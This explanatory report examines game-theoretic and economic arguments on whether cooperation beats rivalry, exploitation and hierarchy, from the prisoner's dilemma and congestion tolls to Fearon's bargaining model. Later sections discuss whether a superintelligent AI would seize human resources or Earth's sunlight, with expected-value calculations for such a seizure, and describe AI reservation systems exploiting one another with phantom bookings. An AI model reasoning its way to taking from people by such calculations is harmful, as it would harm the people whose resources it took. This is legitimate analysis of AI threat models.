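# Does cooperation among intelligent agents beat rivalry, exploitation and hierarchy?

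## What it means for one arrangement to beat another

In game theory and economics, cooperation is action by several agents that leaves them jointly better off than if each acted alone. An agent is anything that chooses among actions and does better under some outcomes than others. People, firms, states and computer programs are all agents in this sense. Cooperation has serious alternatives. Markets and courts deliberately set parties against one another, armies run on orders, and some people do very well by taking what others have made. This report examines the claim that cooperation leaves each intelligent agent involved lastingly better off than any of these alternatives would.

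The answer depends largely on the words "each of them and lastingly", and on what "better off" is compared with. Most of the vocabulary comes from two small examples, a game between two prisoners and a choice between two roads.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two prisoners, Row and Column, sit in separate cells. Each chooses once whether to keep silent, which counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, or confess, which counts as defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* names the four payoffs: the temptation for a sole defector, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection and the sucker's payoff for a sole cooperator. A conventional set of values is 5, 3, 1 and 0, where more is better.

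| Outcome | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Sum | Pareto efficient? | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | No | Yes |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in either case, and Column can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) set out the idea for games with any finite number of players. A situation is a social dilemma when each party gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

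A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, such as the move from 1, 1 to 3, 3. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no such improvement on it is possible. This is a weak standard, since three of the four outcomes in the table meet it, including the two in which one player gets nothing. The game is a dilemma because two self-interested players reach the only inefficient outcome.

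Whether a change is an improvement depends on the baseline, meaning what each party gets without cooperation (the "disagreement point" in bargaining theory). Here the baseline is 1 each. But suppose Row already defects while Column cooperates, and Row can keep things that way. Mutual cooperation would then raise the sum from 5 to 6 but lower Row's payoff by 2, so it would no longer be a Pareto improvement. If the payoffs are in money, Column could buy Row's consent with a side payment of 2.5, leaving Row with 5.5 and Column with 0.5. Both would gain, but almost all of the old inequality would remain because it was already part of the baseline.

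Adding the players' payoffs to get joint welfare requires more information than the prisoner's dilemma strictly provides. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the payoffs are only ordinal, so they rank the outcomes without measuring the distances between them. A ranking is enough to identify a Pareto improvement, but adding Row's 3 to Column's 3 makes sense only if the two numbers are in a common unit. Traffic is a better example of a case with a common unit than prison is.

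### The price of anarchy

Roughgarden (2020), in *Resource Augmentation*, gives an example in which two roads join a suburb to a station. The long road takes an hour however many drivers use it. The short road gets slower as it fills, and takes x hours when a fraction x of all the drivers is on it. As long as anybody is on the long road, the short one takes less than an hour, so drivers keep switching until all of them are on the short road and every trip takes an hour. If the drivers were divided evenly instead, half would spend an hour and half would spend 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. No other division does better, since the average in hours is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = ½.

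The price of anarchy is the cost of the equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable cost, here 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3. If a game has several equilibria, the calculation uses the worst one. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it in 2001, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017).

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3 in any network where the delay on every road is a linear function of its traffic. With steeper delays, it can be higher. If the short road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, every driver still takes it and spends an hour, while the best division sends about a fifth of the drivers the long way round and lowers the average to roughly 0.28 hours. The price of anarchy is then about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises.

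A second theorem in the same paper weakens the case for coordination. Under very general conditions, selfish drivers spend no more time in total than twice as many perfectly coordinated drivers would. Roughgarden derives a design rule from this for a standard model of queueing delay, in which doubling the capacity of every link lets uncoordinated traffic do at least as well as optimal routing did on the old network. Extra capacity can therefore substitute for coordination, so a case for cooperating has to compare what it takes to organise cooperation with what it takes to do without it.

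### Larger, shared, lasting

Saying that one arrangement beats another may mean that it produces a larger total benefit, that every party gains, or that it lasts. Not all of these claims hold in the roads example.

The even split has a lower total travel time than the free-for-all, and it is a Pareto improvement, since nobody's trip gets longer. But the whole saving goes to the half of the drivers who keep the short road. Those on the long road still take an hour, so a driver whom the planner sends that way would be right to ask what she gains.

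The ratio of 4/3 doesn't show this, because the same ratio arises in a network where coordination helps everybody, a puzzle that Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968 and that Roughgarden and Tardos retell. There are two routes, each made of one road that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. Drivers divide evenly, and each spends an hour and a half. Then a free, instantaneous link opens between the midpoints, so a driver can take both x roads. Everyone does, both roads fill up, and every trip now takes two hours. A pact to ignore the link would save each driver thirty minutes, but it would collapse, because a driver who broke it while the others kept it would finish the trip in an hour.

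The even split in the two-road case has the same weakness, because anyone on the long road can save nearly half an hour by switching. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has it too, since each player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Repeated play can change that, because a defector then has future rewards to lose. An arrangement can be unstable even if it produces a larger total or makes every party better off.

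A toll can make the best division of traffic an equilibrium by charging each driver for the delay she causes others. When half the drivers take the short road, each of them adds half an hour to the others' combined travel time. With a toll worth half an hour of a driver's time, the half-hour trip on the short road is no more attractive than the hour-long trip on the long one, so nobody has a reason to switch. But the toll alone leaves no driver better off, because those on the short road save thirty minutes and pay the equivalent in money. The entire saving, an average of a quarter of an hour per driver, goes to whoever collects the toll. If the collector returns the money in equal shares, every driver ends up as well off as if her trip took 45 minutes with no toll. Total travel time is then lower, every driver gains, and the arrangement lasts as long as the toll does.

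Arthur Pigou described the two roads in 1920, without numbers, and recommended a tax on the crowded one. Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the crowded road would set the efficient toll unprompted, as McDonald (2013) recounts in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*. Knight's claim holds in the numerical version. An owner who charges t attracts a fraction 1 − t of the drivers. Revenue, t(1 − t), is highest at the efficient toll, t = ½, and the owner then keeps the whole gain.

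Either way, the price has to be set separately for each road. According to *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026), pricing priority lanes at the marginal cost of their traffic reproduces the best flow exactly. But in some networks with linear delays, even the best single price for all lanes leaves a price of anarchy arbitrarily close to 4/3, which is the worst case for linear networks with no price at all.

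All these verdicts also depend on whose payoffs are counted. Knight's solution saves a quarter of the total cost when the road's owner is included, but no one else gains from it. The prisoners cooperate with each other by staying silent, but the payoff table leaves out the public, which wants the crime solved. Sellers who agree to keep prices high also cooperate, at their customers' expense, and economists call this collusion.

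### Four kinds of arrangement

In a cooperative arrangement, the parties adjust their actions to one another for a joint gain, and each keeps some say over the terms. In an adversarial arrangement, each party pursues its own payoff against the others, usually within rules, as in a market or a trial. In an exploitative arrangement, one party raises its own payoff by lowering that of a party who cooperates, as Row does at 5, 0. In a hierarchical arrangement, one party decides and the rest carry out the decision.

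Few real institutions belong to only one kind. A firm is a hierarchy in which managers assign work, but it also competes with other firms for customers, and its founders may have agreed on their shares as equals. The earlier prisoner's dilemma also becomes a mixed case if a boss fines every defector 3. Defecting then yields 2 against a cooperator and −2 against another defector, while cooperating still yields 3 and 0, so both players cooperate. The result could be classed as cooperation or hierarchy. Joint welfare rises from 2 to 6 before the boss is paid, so the arrangement beats the baseline only if the boss's salary is less than 4.

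Pure rivalry is also rarer than it seems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a standard catalogue of two-player games in which each player has two moves and ranks the possible outcomes. There are 144 distinct games of this kind, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. When a third player is added, at least two of the three usually have something to cooperate on, if only against the other. The question of whether cooperation beats competition in general therefore has no clear meaning, but one can compare two particular arrangements for stated parties, taking into account the resources needed to run each.

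### Artificial agents and Cooperative AI

Much of the recent evidence comes from software. A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes game theory as specifying what a rational outcome is, and reinforcement learning as specifying a procedure by which an agent could reach one through experience. Researchers often let each learner treat the other players as part of its surroundings. This is sound when the others' behaviour is fixed, but it fails when everyone is learning at once, because what a learner knows about its opponents goes out of date as they change.

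A large language model is a system trained to produce text. A language-model agent is such a model acting in steps through tools, moves or messages. An experimenter can describe the prisoner's dilemma to the agent in words and read its move from the reply, even if it has never played the game. Its choice may reflect the payoffs, what people have written about such situations, the developer's later training and the wording of the instructions.

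Dafoe and colleagues, most of them then at DeepMind, proposed Cooperative AI as a research programme in 2020. They defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They took the agents' basic preferences as given. They called aligning a machine's preferences with its owner's a "vertical" problem, because one party is clearly in charge. The new field would focus mainly on "horizontal" problems, which involve several parties whose preferences all count. They were motivated partly by an imbalance in the literature. When machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers cited work on multi-agent situations, around 10 to 15 per cent of those citations went to games of pure conflict, such as chess and go, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

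They acknowledge that, under their definition, better cooperative skill necessarily improves the welfare of those who cooperate. Anyone who adopts the definition has therefore already granted part of the claim that cooperation beats the alternatives. The definition leaves open how the parties divide the gain, whether the arrangement lasts once a party is first tempted to defect, what resources it takes to run, and how it affects everyone outside it.

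The founding paper has a section on the downsides of its own programme, which begins with how cooperation can harm outsiders through exclusion and collusion. Reputation systems on criminal markets help criminals trust one another, and bidders in an auction can agree on prices. Cooperation and coercion also draw on the same skills, according to the paper. Understanding what a partner wants helps an agent equally in finding a good deal and in finding where the partner is vulnerable. An agent that can make its promises credible can also make its threats credible.

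## The case that cooperation wins

Most arguments that cooperation wins are about agents who care only about their own payoffs. Such agents can punish a defector if they expect to meet again, and they have less reason to fight over their shares when the total is vastly larger. An agent who exploits others also gives them a reason to change, which can spoil whatever it was exploiting.

### Repetition

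Suppose the two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no known last round. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives now to a payoff one round away. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. From here on, the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are amounts, not just ranks.

Both players adopt a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever. Write T, R and P for the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs. A player who keeps cooperating gets R + δR + δ²R + …, which comes to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

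R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, always cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. At δ = 0.3, defecting is worth about 5.4 and cooperating about 4.3. If δ is the chance of another round, the threshold isn't demanding, because at 0.5 the game lasts only two rounds on average.

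This threat works only if players believe it, and they have reason to, because once both are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. More generally, LSE's lecture notes *Repeated Games* prove that playing a one-shot Nash equilibrium in every round, whatever has happened before, is itself an equilibrium of the repeated game. Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) used the threat of permanent reversion to a one-shot Nash equilibrium to show that patient enough players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to that equilibrium.

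The folk theorem, so called because game theorists widely knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, goes further. If the players discount the future little enough, some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields any average payoffs that a mixture of outcomes could produce, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold her down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player must get more than 1, because she can guarantee herself that much by defecting. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version in which every threat is credible. It holds for any two-player game, and for larger groups under a condition that lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment.

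So selfish agents can sustain cooperation without a ruler, an idea Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs made famous in the 1980s. But the theorem also covers many arrangements besides cooperation. In each arrangement below, any departure from the pattern triggers permanent defection.

| Arrangement | Row's average | Column's average | Sum | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
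| Both always defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | Any |
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| They take turns defecting alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Column always cooperates, Row defects every second round | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | About 0.84 |

The last arrangement is exploitation, and Column goes along with it because a breakdown would leave her with 1. It requires more patience than mutual cooperation does, but the theorem assumes patient players. Constant defection is stable however patient the players are. Repetition makes good outcomes possible without making them likely, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach.

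Uncertainty about when the game will end also matters. If both players know which round is last, they defect in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that people often do cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation is a small chance that the opponent is an irrational type who would cooperate or retaliate anyway, which makes a reputation worth keeping. But they also prove that varying the kind of irrationality, however improbable it is, can produce the whole range of outcomes found in the infinite game, so the choice among equilibria remains open.

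### Abundance

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a different argument in a 2018 talk in London. He expects AI to automate most production, including developing new technology, and so to expand resources enormously. He uses the name "Paretotopia" for the outcomes this would make possible in which all parties gain greatly.

In his illustration, two parties divide a stock of resources. Each values resources by their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same to it. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If each party starts with half a unit, their gains and losses can be measured in doublings.

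| Total resources | Gain from an equal split | Gain from taking 90% | Change for the party left with 10% | Chance of success that makes trying for 90% worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0 | 0.85 | −2.32 | Any |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 1.43 | −1.74 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 10.81 | +7.64 | 92% |

Drexler's talk includes the curves but not the odds in the last column, which assume that a failed grab destroys the growth and leaves the grabber where it began. After moderate growth, taking 90 per cent is worth more than twice as much as an equal split, so even a gamble that usually fails can be worthwhile. After a thousandfold increase, taking 90 per cent is worth less than a tenth more than an equal split, so a party would need to be nearly sure of winning. The party left with a tenth would still be 200 times richer than at the start. Drexler suggests that the billionaires could remain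 the richest and build starships, while the global poor would have "only" orbital spacecraft.

This result depends heavily on the assumption about failure. With logarithmic values, abundance discourages fighting only if fighting puts the abundance at risk. Going from a 50 per cent share to a 90 per cent share is worth 0.85 doublings, whatever the total. If the growth arrives whether or not the parties fight, and the loser ends up with the 10 per cent share, the chance of success needed to justify a fight is 73 per cent in all three rows of the table.

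Drexler gives a partial answer in a footnote to his later essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He argues that most people with $100,000 a year would be far keener to double it than to double a windfall of $100 million. If so, the value of wealth grows more slowly than its logarithm. The benefit of raising one's share from half to nine-tenths then shrinks as the total grows, and even a small loss from conflict can outweigh it.

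According to the same footnote, the parties must also in effect face a single decision about the whole expansion. A thousandfold increase amounts to about seventeen successive increases of 50 per cent, and if the parties contest each of these separately, the second row applies every time. At 3.5 per cent a year, the essay's figure for typical world growth, the whole expansion would take about two centuries, far longer than anyone plans ahead. The argument therefore holds only if growth is both extremely fast and widely foreseen.

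It also depends on the parties wanting wealth more than they want to be ahead. Suppose each party's payoff is its own gain in doublings minus its rival's. The two payoffs then sum to zero however large the total is and however it is divided, so no division benefits both. If the rivalry is milder and each party subtracts only half its rival's gain, both still benefit from an equal split, but the chance of success that would justify trying for 90 per cent of the thousandfold total falls from 92 to 71 per cent.

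Drexler accepts that concern for status limits how far goals can align, though he expects high living standards for everyone to soften it. He considers the desire for power over others a harder problem, because people object to a rival's wealth partly out of fear of how the rival will use it. He answers that even very unequal parties could have reliable defences against one another. He treats this as central to the whole prospect but leaves the argument for it to further work.

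### Adaptation

The first two arguments leave open how a group reaches a good equilibrium rather than a bad one. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (June 2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues define cooperation as the negotiation through which a society selects beneficial equilibria and avoids harmful ones. They criticize what they call solipsistic AI design, which treats the world, including other agents, as a fixed source of feedback. They argue that a superintelligence built this way would probably not be cooperative, however good it was at solving tasks.

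They imagine three competing AI reservation systems in San Francisco on a Friday evening in 2027. Each learns to make phantom bookings to secure more seats for its own users. The restaurants' systems overbook in response, and pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand. Every system does its job, but hundreds of people can't get a table while restaurants listed as fully booked have empty ones.

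The general claim is that one-sided optimisation undermines itself. A system exploits a pattern it learned from past data, but the pattern held only because other people behaved in a certain way, and exploiting it gives them a reason to change. The total effect of exploiting it a little harder is the direct gain if everyone else's behaviour stayed the same, plus the effect of their response.

Suppose a reservation system gains 3 from one more phantom booking if restaurants don't respond, but loses 2 for each extra table they overbook. If each phantom booking leads restaurants to overbook by r tables, its net value to the system is 3 − 2r. Phantom bookings therefore harm the system when r exceeds 1.5, even though its historical data still show a gain of 3.

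Trivedi and colleagues prove a general version of this, provided that the others respond in their own best interest and that their responses vary smoothly, hurt the exploiter and are "sufficiently large". The last condition matters most, because if the victims can't respond, r is zero and the exploiter keeps its 3 indefinitely.

Trivedi and colleagues stress that developers can update an AI system in days, while laws, skills and social norms take weeks, months or years to change. They rightly present this gap as a danger to society, but it also weakens the claim that exploiters defeat themselves. An exploiter who makes 3 a day for a hundred days before anyone responds can then stop and keep the 300. Financial markets are the best case for that claim, since traders tend to compete away any exploitable pattern. Yet even there, large price differences between cryptocurrency exchanges often lasted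 for days, according to research that Trivedi and colleagues cite.

In some of the paper's other examples, optimisers harm people without harming themselves. Pricing algorithms make money when they learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Recommendation systems that increase polarisation may still hold users' attention, which was their objective. Such harms give a society reason to want cooperation, but they don't make cooperating in the optimiser's own interest.

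Trivedi and colleagues think that even a very capable optimiser can't simply predict how everyone will respond, because the others will react to its predictions too. Modelling an opponent who is modelling you leads to a regress, which you can cut short only by treating someone's behaviour as fixed again. This is a good argument against perfect foresight, but an exploiter needs only enough foresight to stay ahead of the people it exploits.

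They also reject the idea that competition alone will produce cooperation. Selection can favour cooperators when partners meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can punish defectors, and when selection works faster than the damage builds up. But AI systems often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or operate them through shell companies that hide who is accountable.

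The earlier derivation shows how much recognition matters. Suppose a defector has a chance q of going unrecognised when she returns, in which case her partners cooperate as before. With the standard payoffs, cooperation then holds only if the discount factor is at least 1/(2 − q). This minimum is 0.5 when partners always recognise her, 0.67 when they do so half the time, and 1 when they never do. No player who discounts the future at all can reach 1. Trivedi and colleagues want designers to restore the missing conditions by building institutions such as reputation systems and rules for agent marketplaces. Someone has to pay for those institutions and enforce them, as with the boss who fined defectors.

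The paper's definition creates a problem for the claim that cooperation beats rivalry, because it lets competition between individuals count as cooperation whenever it helps a society select good equilibria. A price war that benefits customers could then count as a success for cooperation, and the comparison with rivalry would lose most of its content. The definition also depends on a measure of which equilibria are good. The paper suggests either the sum of the parties' payoffs or the payoff of the worst-off party, and these can disagree. In the table of repeated games, Row's exploitation of Column has a higher total payoff than taking turns (5.5 against 5), but the worst-off party gets more from taking turns (2.5 against 1.5).

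### Intelligence as a social product

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. On their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let each generation build on what the previous one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. They describe the Sumerian system of grain accounts as functionally more intelligent than the scribe who kept them, who did not understand what the system did for the economy.

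They see something similar inside reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. In earlier work on two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, they found passages resembling a debate between perspectives, with questions and corrections. Amplifying this pattern improved accuracy on hard problems. They also report that such patterns become more common when developers reward a model only for right answers.

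This is evidence that exchanging views can improve reasoning, but it isn't a test of cooperation between separate agents. The perspectives inside one model share a single reward, so none of them can gain by defecting. Evans and colleagues also don't claim that cooperation alone makes groups effective. They list hierarchy and structured disagreement among the features of effective groups, treat conflict as a resource, and expect the next leap to come from interaction that is both cooperative and competitive. Bureaucracy, one of their main historical examples, is largely a system of command. We also can't tell from the grain system's intelligence whether the scribe was better off working in it.

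*Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, connects collective intelligence more directly to individual benefit. It describes civilisation as already a superintelligence because it combines specialists' knowledge to solve problems that none could solve alone. Consent links this to individual benefit, since people who trade voluntarily expect to gain by their own standards. The argument covers only those whose consent the system requires, and the chapter itself attributes atrocities against animals to the lack of voluntary arrangements between species.

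According to the chapter, trade should benefit both AI systems and people even if the AI systems are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a strong producer can make 10 tables or 10 chairs in a day, or any mix in between, while a weak one can make 1 table or 4 chairs. If each divides the day equally, the strong producer has 5 tables and 5 chairs, and the weak one has half a table and 2 chairs. Suppose instead that the weak producer makes only chairs and trades one for half a table, leaving it with half a table and 3 chairs. The strong producer makes 5.5 tables and 4.5 chairs and, after the trade, has 5 tables and 5.5 chairs. Both have as many tables as before and more chairs.

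The Foresight Institute says all this holds only if the rest of the world remains much bigger than any single party. Comparative advantage means that a stronger party does better by trading with a weaker one than by ignoring it. In the example, the strong producer gains half a chair a day by trading, but it would gain four a day if it could take the weak producer's whole output at no cost.

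## The case that the stronger party does better by taking

Comparative advantage shows that a strong party gains more by trading with a weak one than by ignoring it. But a party that is strong enough can also take what the weak one has. The case for taking is that it often yields more than trade, and that even the terms of a peaceful settlement reflect what each side could get by force.

### Trading, ignoring and seizing

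In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is better at making both goods. Yet if it makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, both countries eat as much as before and work less. If Freedonia can instead force the Sylvanians to make its food as well as their own, it saves all 26 hours of its own work, rather than the one hour that trade saves. Forced labour is therefore better for Freedonia than trade unless guarding the workers takes at least 25 hours.

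Yudkowsky objects that the theorem takes each party's survival for granted. When cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work no longer always paid for their hay. Likewise, to Europeans, the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accepts that the theorem doesn't protect the weak but gives a different reason. David Ricardo's original model compares trade with self-sufficiency, so it applies only to parties who own themselves and can choose to be left alone. Horses never had that choice. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to do the work it was comparatively good at, but his preferences would determine how much the Portuguese consumed. The reply also corrects Yudkowsky by pointing out that Ricardo's model does imply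 that Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully, although they may have grown richer still by taking the land.

Another post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, puts numbers on the temptation. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, both gain, and the AI saves 10 joules. But with the 10,000 joules that the person used, the AI could have made 500 videos. If a failed seizure costs the AI only the trade it would otherwise have had, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is enough to justify the attempt. (The post suggests that one in fifty thousand would do, which is too low if the AI loses a day's trade by failing.)

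In this example, secure ownership would protect the person much better than her skills do. Her video can't sell for more than the 20 joules the AI would use to make one, which is a five-hundredth of the energy she put into it. If the AI couldn't take her energy, she could stop making videos and sell the energy for far more.

Yudkowsky also argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not leave Earth alone merely because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. For an AI that could capture all of that light, sparing Earth's share would be like a man with $170 billion giving away $77. Yudkowsky argues that the small size of the loss gives the AI no reason to accept it unless it cares about something on Earth.

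That is right if the AI loses nothing by taking the sunlight, but a very small risk would change the calculation. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, as in Drexler's argument about abundance, the last 4.5 ten-billionths of the sunlight is worth less than a billionth as much as a doubling of resources, so a one-in-a-billion chance of losing half of everything would outweigh it. The AI would need to be almost perfectly safe from retaliation or accident, or to value extra resources much more than the logarithm implies.

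### Bargaining under threat

Using force usually brings losses even for the stronger party, which gives the weaker one something to bargain with. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, when they could avoid the losses of war by agreeing in advance to a division that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose a strong side and a weak side dispute a prize worth 1. The strong side would win a war with probability p. Whoever wins, the strong side loses c from fighting and the weak side loses d, measured as fractions of the prize. War is then worth p − c to the strong side and 1 − p − d to the weak side. Both sides would rather accept a peaceful division than fight if it gives the strong side more than p − c and less than p + d. Such a division exists whenever the combined loss, c + d, is positive.

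Suppose the strong side wins with probability 0.95 and fighting costs each side 0.02.

| Outcome | Strong side | Weak side | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Peace on the strong side's best terms | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Peace on the weak side's best terms | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1 |

Peace is a Pareto improvement on war, but it leaves the weak side with at most 7 per cent of the prize. This is its 5 per cent chance of winning plus the 2 per cent of the prize that a war would cost its opponent. The weak side can get more by raising the cost of attacking it, but not by being more productive or deserving. If its own cost of fighting rose to 5 per cent of the prize, it would expect to gain nothing from war, and the strong side could demand the whole prize.

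Fearon assumes that the prize is divisible, that neither side likes gambling, and that there is a true probability of victory. Bargaining can still fail if the sides have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. It can also fail between fully informed sides if the balance of power is about to change.

Suppose the prize pays 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war this year settles who gets both payments. The strong side would win with probability 0.95 this year but only 0.5 next year, and fighting still costs each side 0.02 of whatever is at stake. Attacking now is worth 2 × 0.93 = 1.86 to the strong side. The weak side can give up this year's entire payment to prevent an attack, but next year it could get 0.48 by fighting, so it won't concede more than 0.52 then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.52 = 1.52 to the strong side, so it attacks now.

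Both sides would prefer a deal in which the weak side gave up all of this year's payment and most of next year's. But the weak side would then get at most 0.14 next year, when it could get 0.48 by fighting, and it can't bind itself now to accept so little. In this example, the strong side attacks if its chance of winning next year is below 0.84. With ten more annual payments at stake instead of one, it would attack if its later chance of winning was below about 0.90. Fearon stresses that the cause of such a preventive war is the inability to make a binding promise, since a change in power alone wouldn't rule out a deal.

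Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. A party that concedes such a thing is weaker in the next round of bargaining.

If the strong side is gaining power, it doesn't need to hurry. Once it is certain to win a war and would lose only 0.001 of the prize's value by fighting, the weak side can't hope for more than 0.001 of the prize, and so loses nearly everything without a war.

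### Ruthless expansion

Fearon assumes that both sides would rather avoid the cost of fighting, but he makes an exception for states that enjoy war. Suppose the strong side regards war as a benefit worth 0.03 instead of a cost of 0.02. It then expects 0.98 from fighting, but the weak side won't concede more than 0.97, so no deal satisfies both.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a broader version of this problem in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He expects human labour to become uncompetitive eventually. Human values could still shape the future if capable AI systems worked to promote them, and he asks whether those values would then be at a disadvantage against more ruthless ones.

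Carlsmith distinguishes this from an arms race, which coordination can in principle solve because every party would prefer that all of them spent less. He worries more about failures of what Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use. Under this assumption, a utilitarian could compete with a paperclip-maximizing machine by gathering resources in the same way, then using them to create happiness.

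That wouldn't work against what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" agents, which want to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A rival that wanted to use the galaxy couldn't copy this without destroying most of what it wanted, and the locusts would have no interest in a pact to slow down. Good values could bring other handicaps, such as a refusal to lie or the need to protect fragile human bodies.

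Even a small advantage can matter if it compounds. If two groups start equal and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 9 per cent, the faster group has 71 per cent of the total after a century and 99 per cent after five centuries. But after the first century, the slower group is also more than 5,000 times richer than it was at the start. It could still lose that wealth if the faster group can seize it, or stop growing if the faster group leaves it no room. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence would be easier than attack in space at about 80 per cent, and so estimated the expected loss from leaving locusts unchecked at roughly 20 per cent of the future's value.

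Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false, and that the best futures would require considerable limits on competition. He also finds such limits frightening, because the power to prevent certain kinds of agent from arising could lead to tyranny or stagnation. His argument is about which values survive, and the agents that hold them may not have good lives. A locust world might still contain consciousness and knowledge if these help agents compete, but he thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly destroy much of what people care about.

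### Efficiency in the jungle

Taking doesn't have to be wasteful. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy without property rights and proves some of the same results that economists prove about markets. Agents have a fixed ranking of strength, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without using up any resources. Each agent can consume only a limited amount. An allocation is a jungle equilibrium if no agent wants goods that are unclaimed or that it could take from a weaker agent.

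Such an equilibrium results when the strongest agent chooses its favourite bundle from everything available, the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. If each agent has a single best choice at its turn, the result is Pareto efficient. Any change that hurts nobody must leave the strongest agent's bundle the same, since that agent would be worse off with any other. The second agent already has the best of the rest, so its bundle must also stay the same, and the same reasoning applies to each agent down to the weakest.

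Suppose there are ten loaves and three people, each of whom can eat five. The first two get five each and the third gets none. This is efficient, because feeding the third person means taking bread from someone else. But an equal division would give higher joint welfare if extra loaves matter less to people who already have several. If the value each person gets is the square root of their number of loaves, the total value is 4.5 in the jungle and 5.5 under an equal division.

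Markets can give the same result as force. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a chief owns several houses but wants only gold, and merchants with different amounts of gold each want one house. In a competitive market, the richest merchant gets his favourite house, the second richest gets his favourite of the rest, and so on. If the richer merchants were also stronger, and the chief were weaker than all of them, the jungle would assign the houses in the same way.

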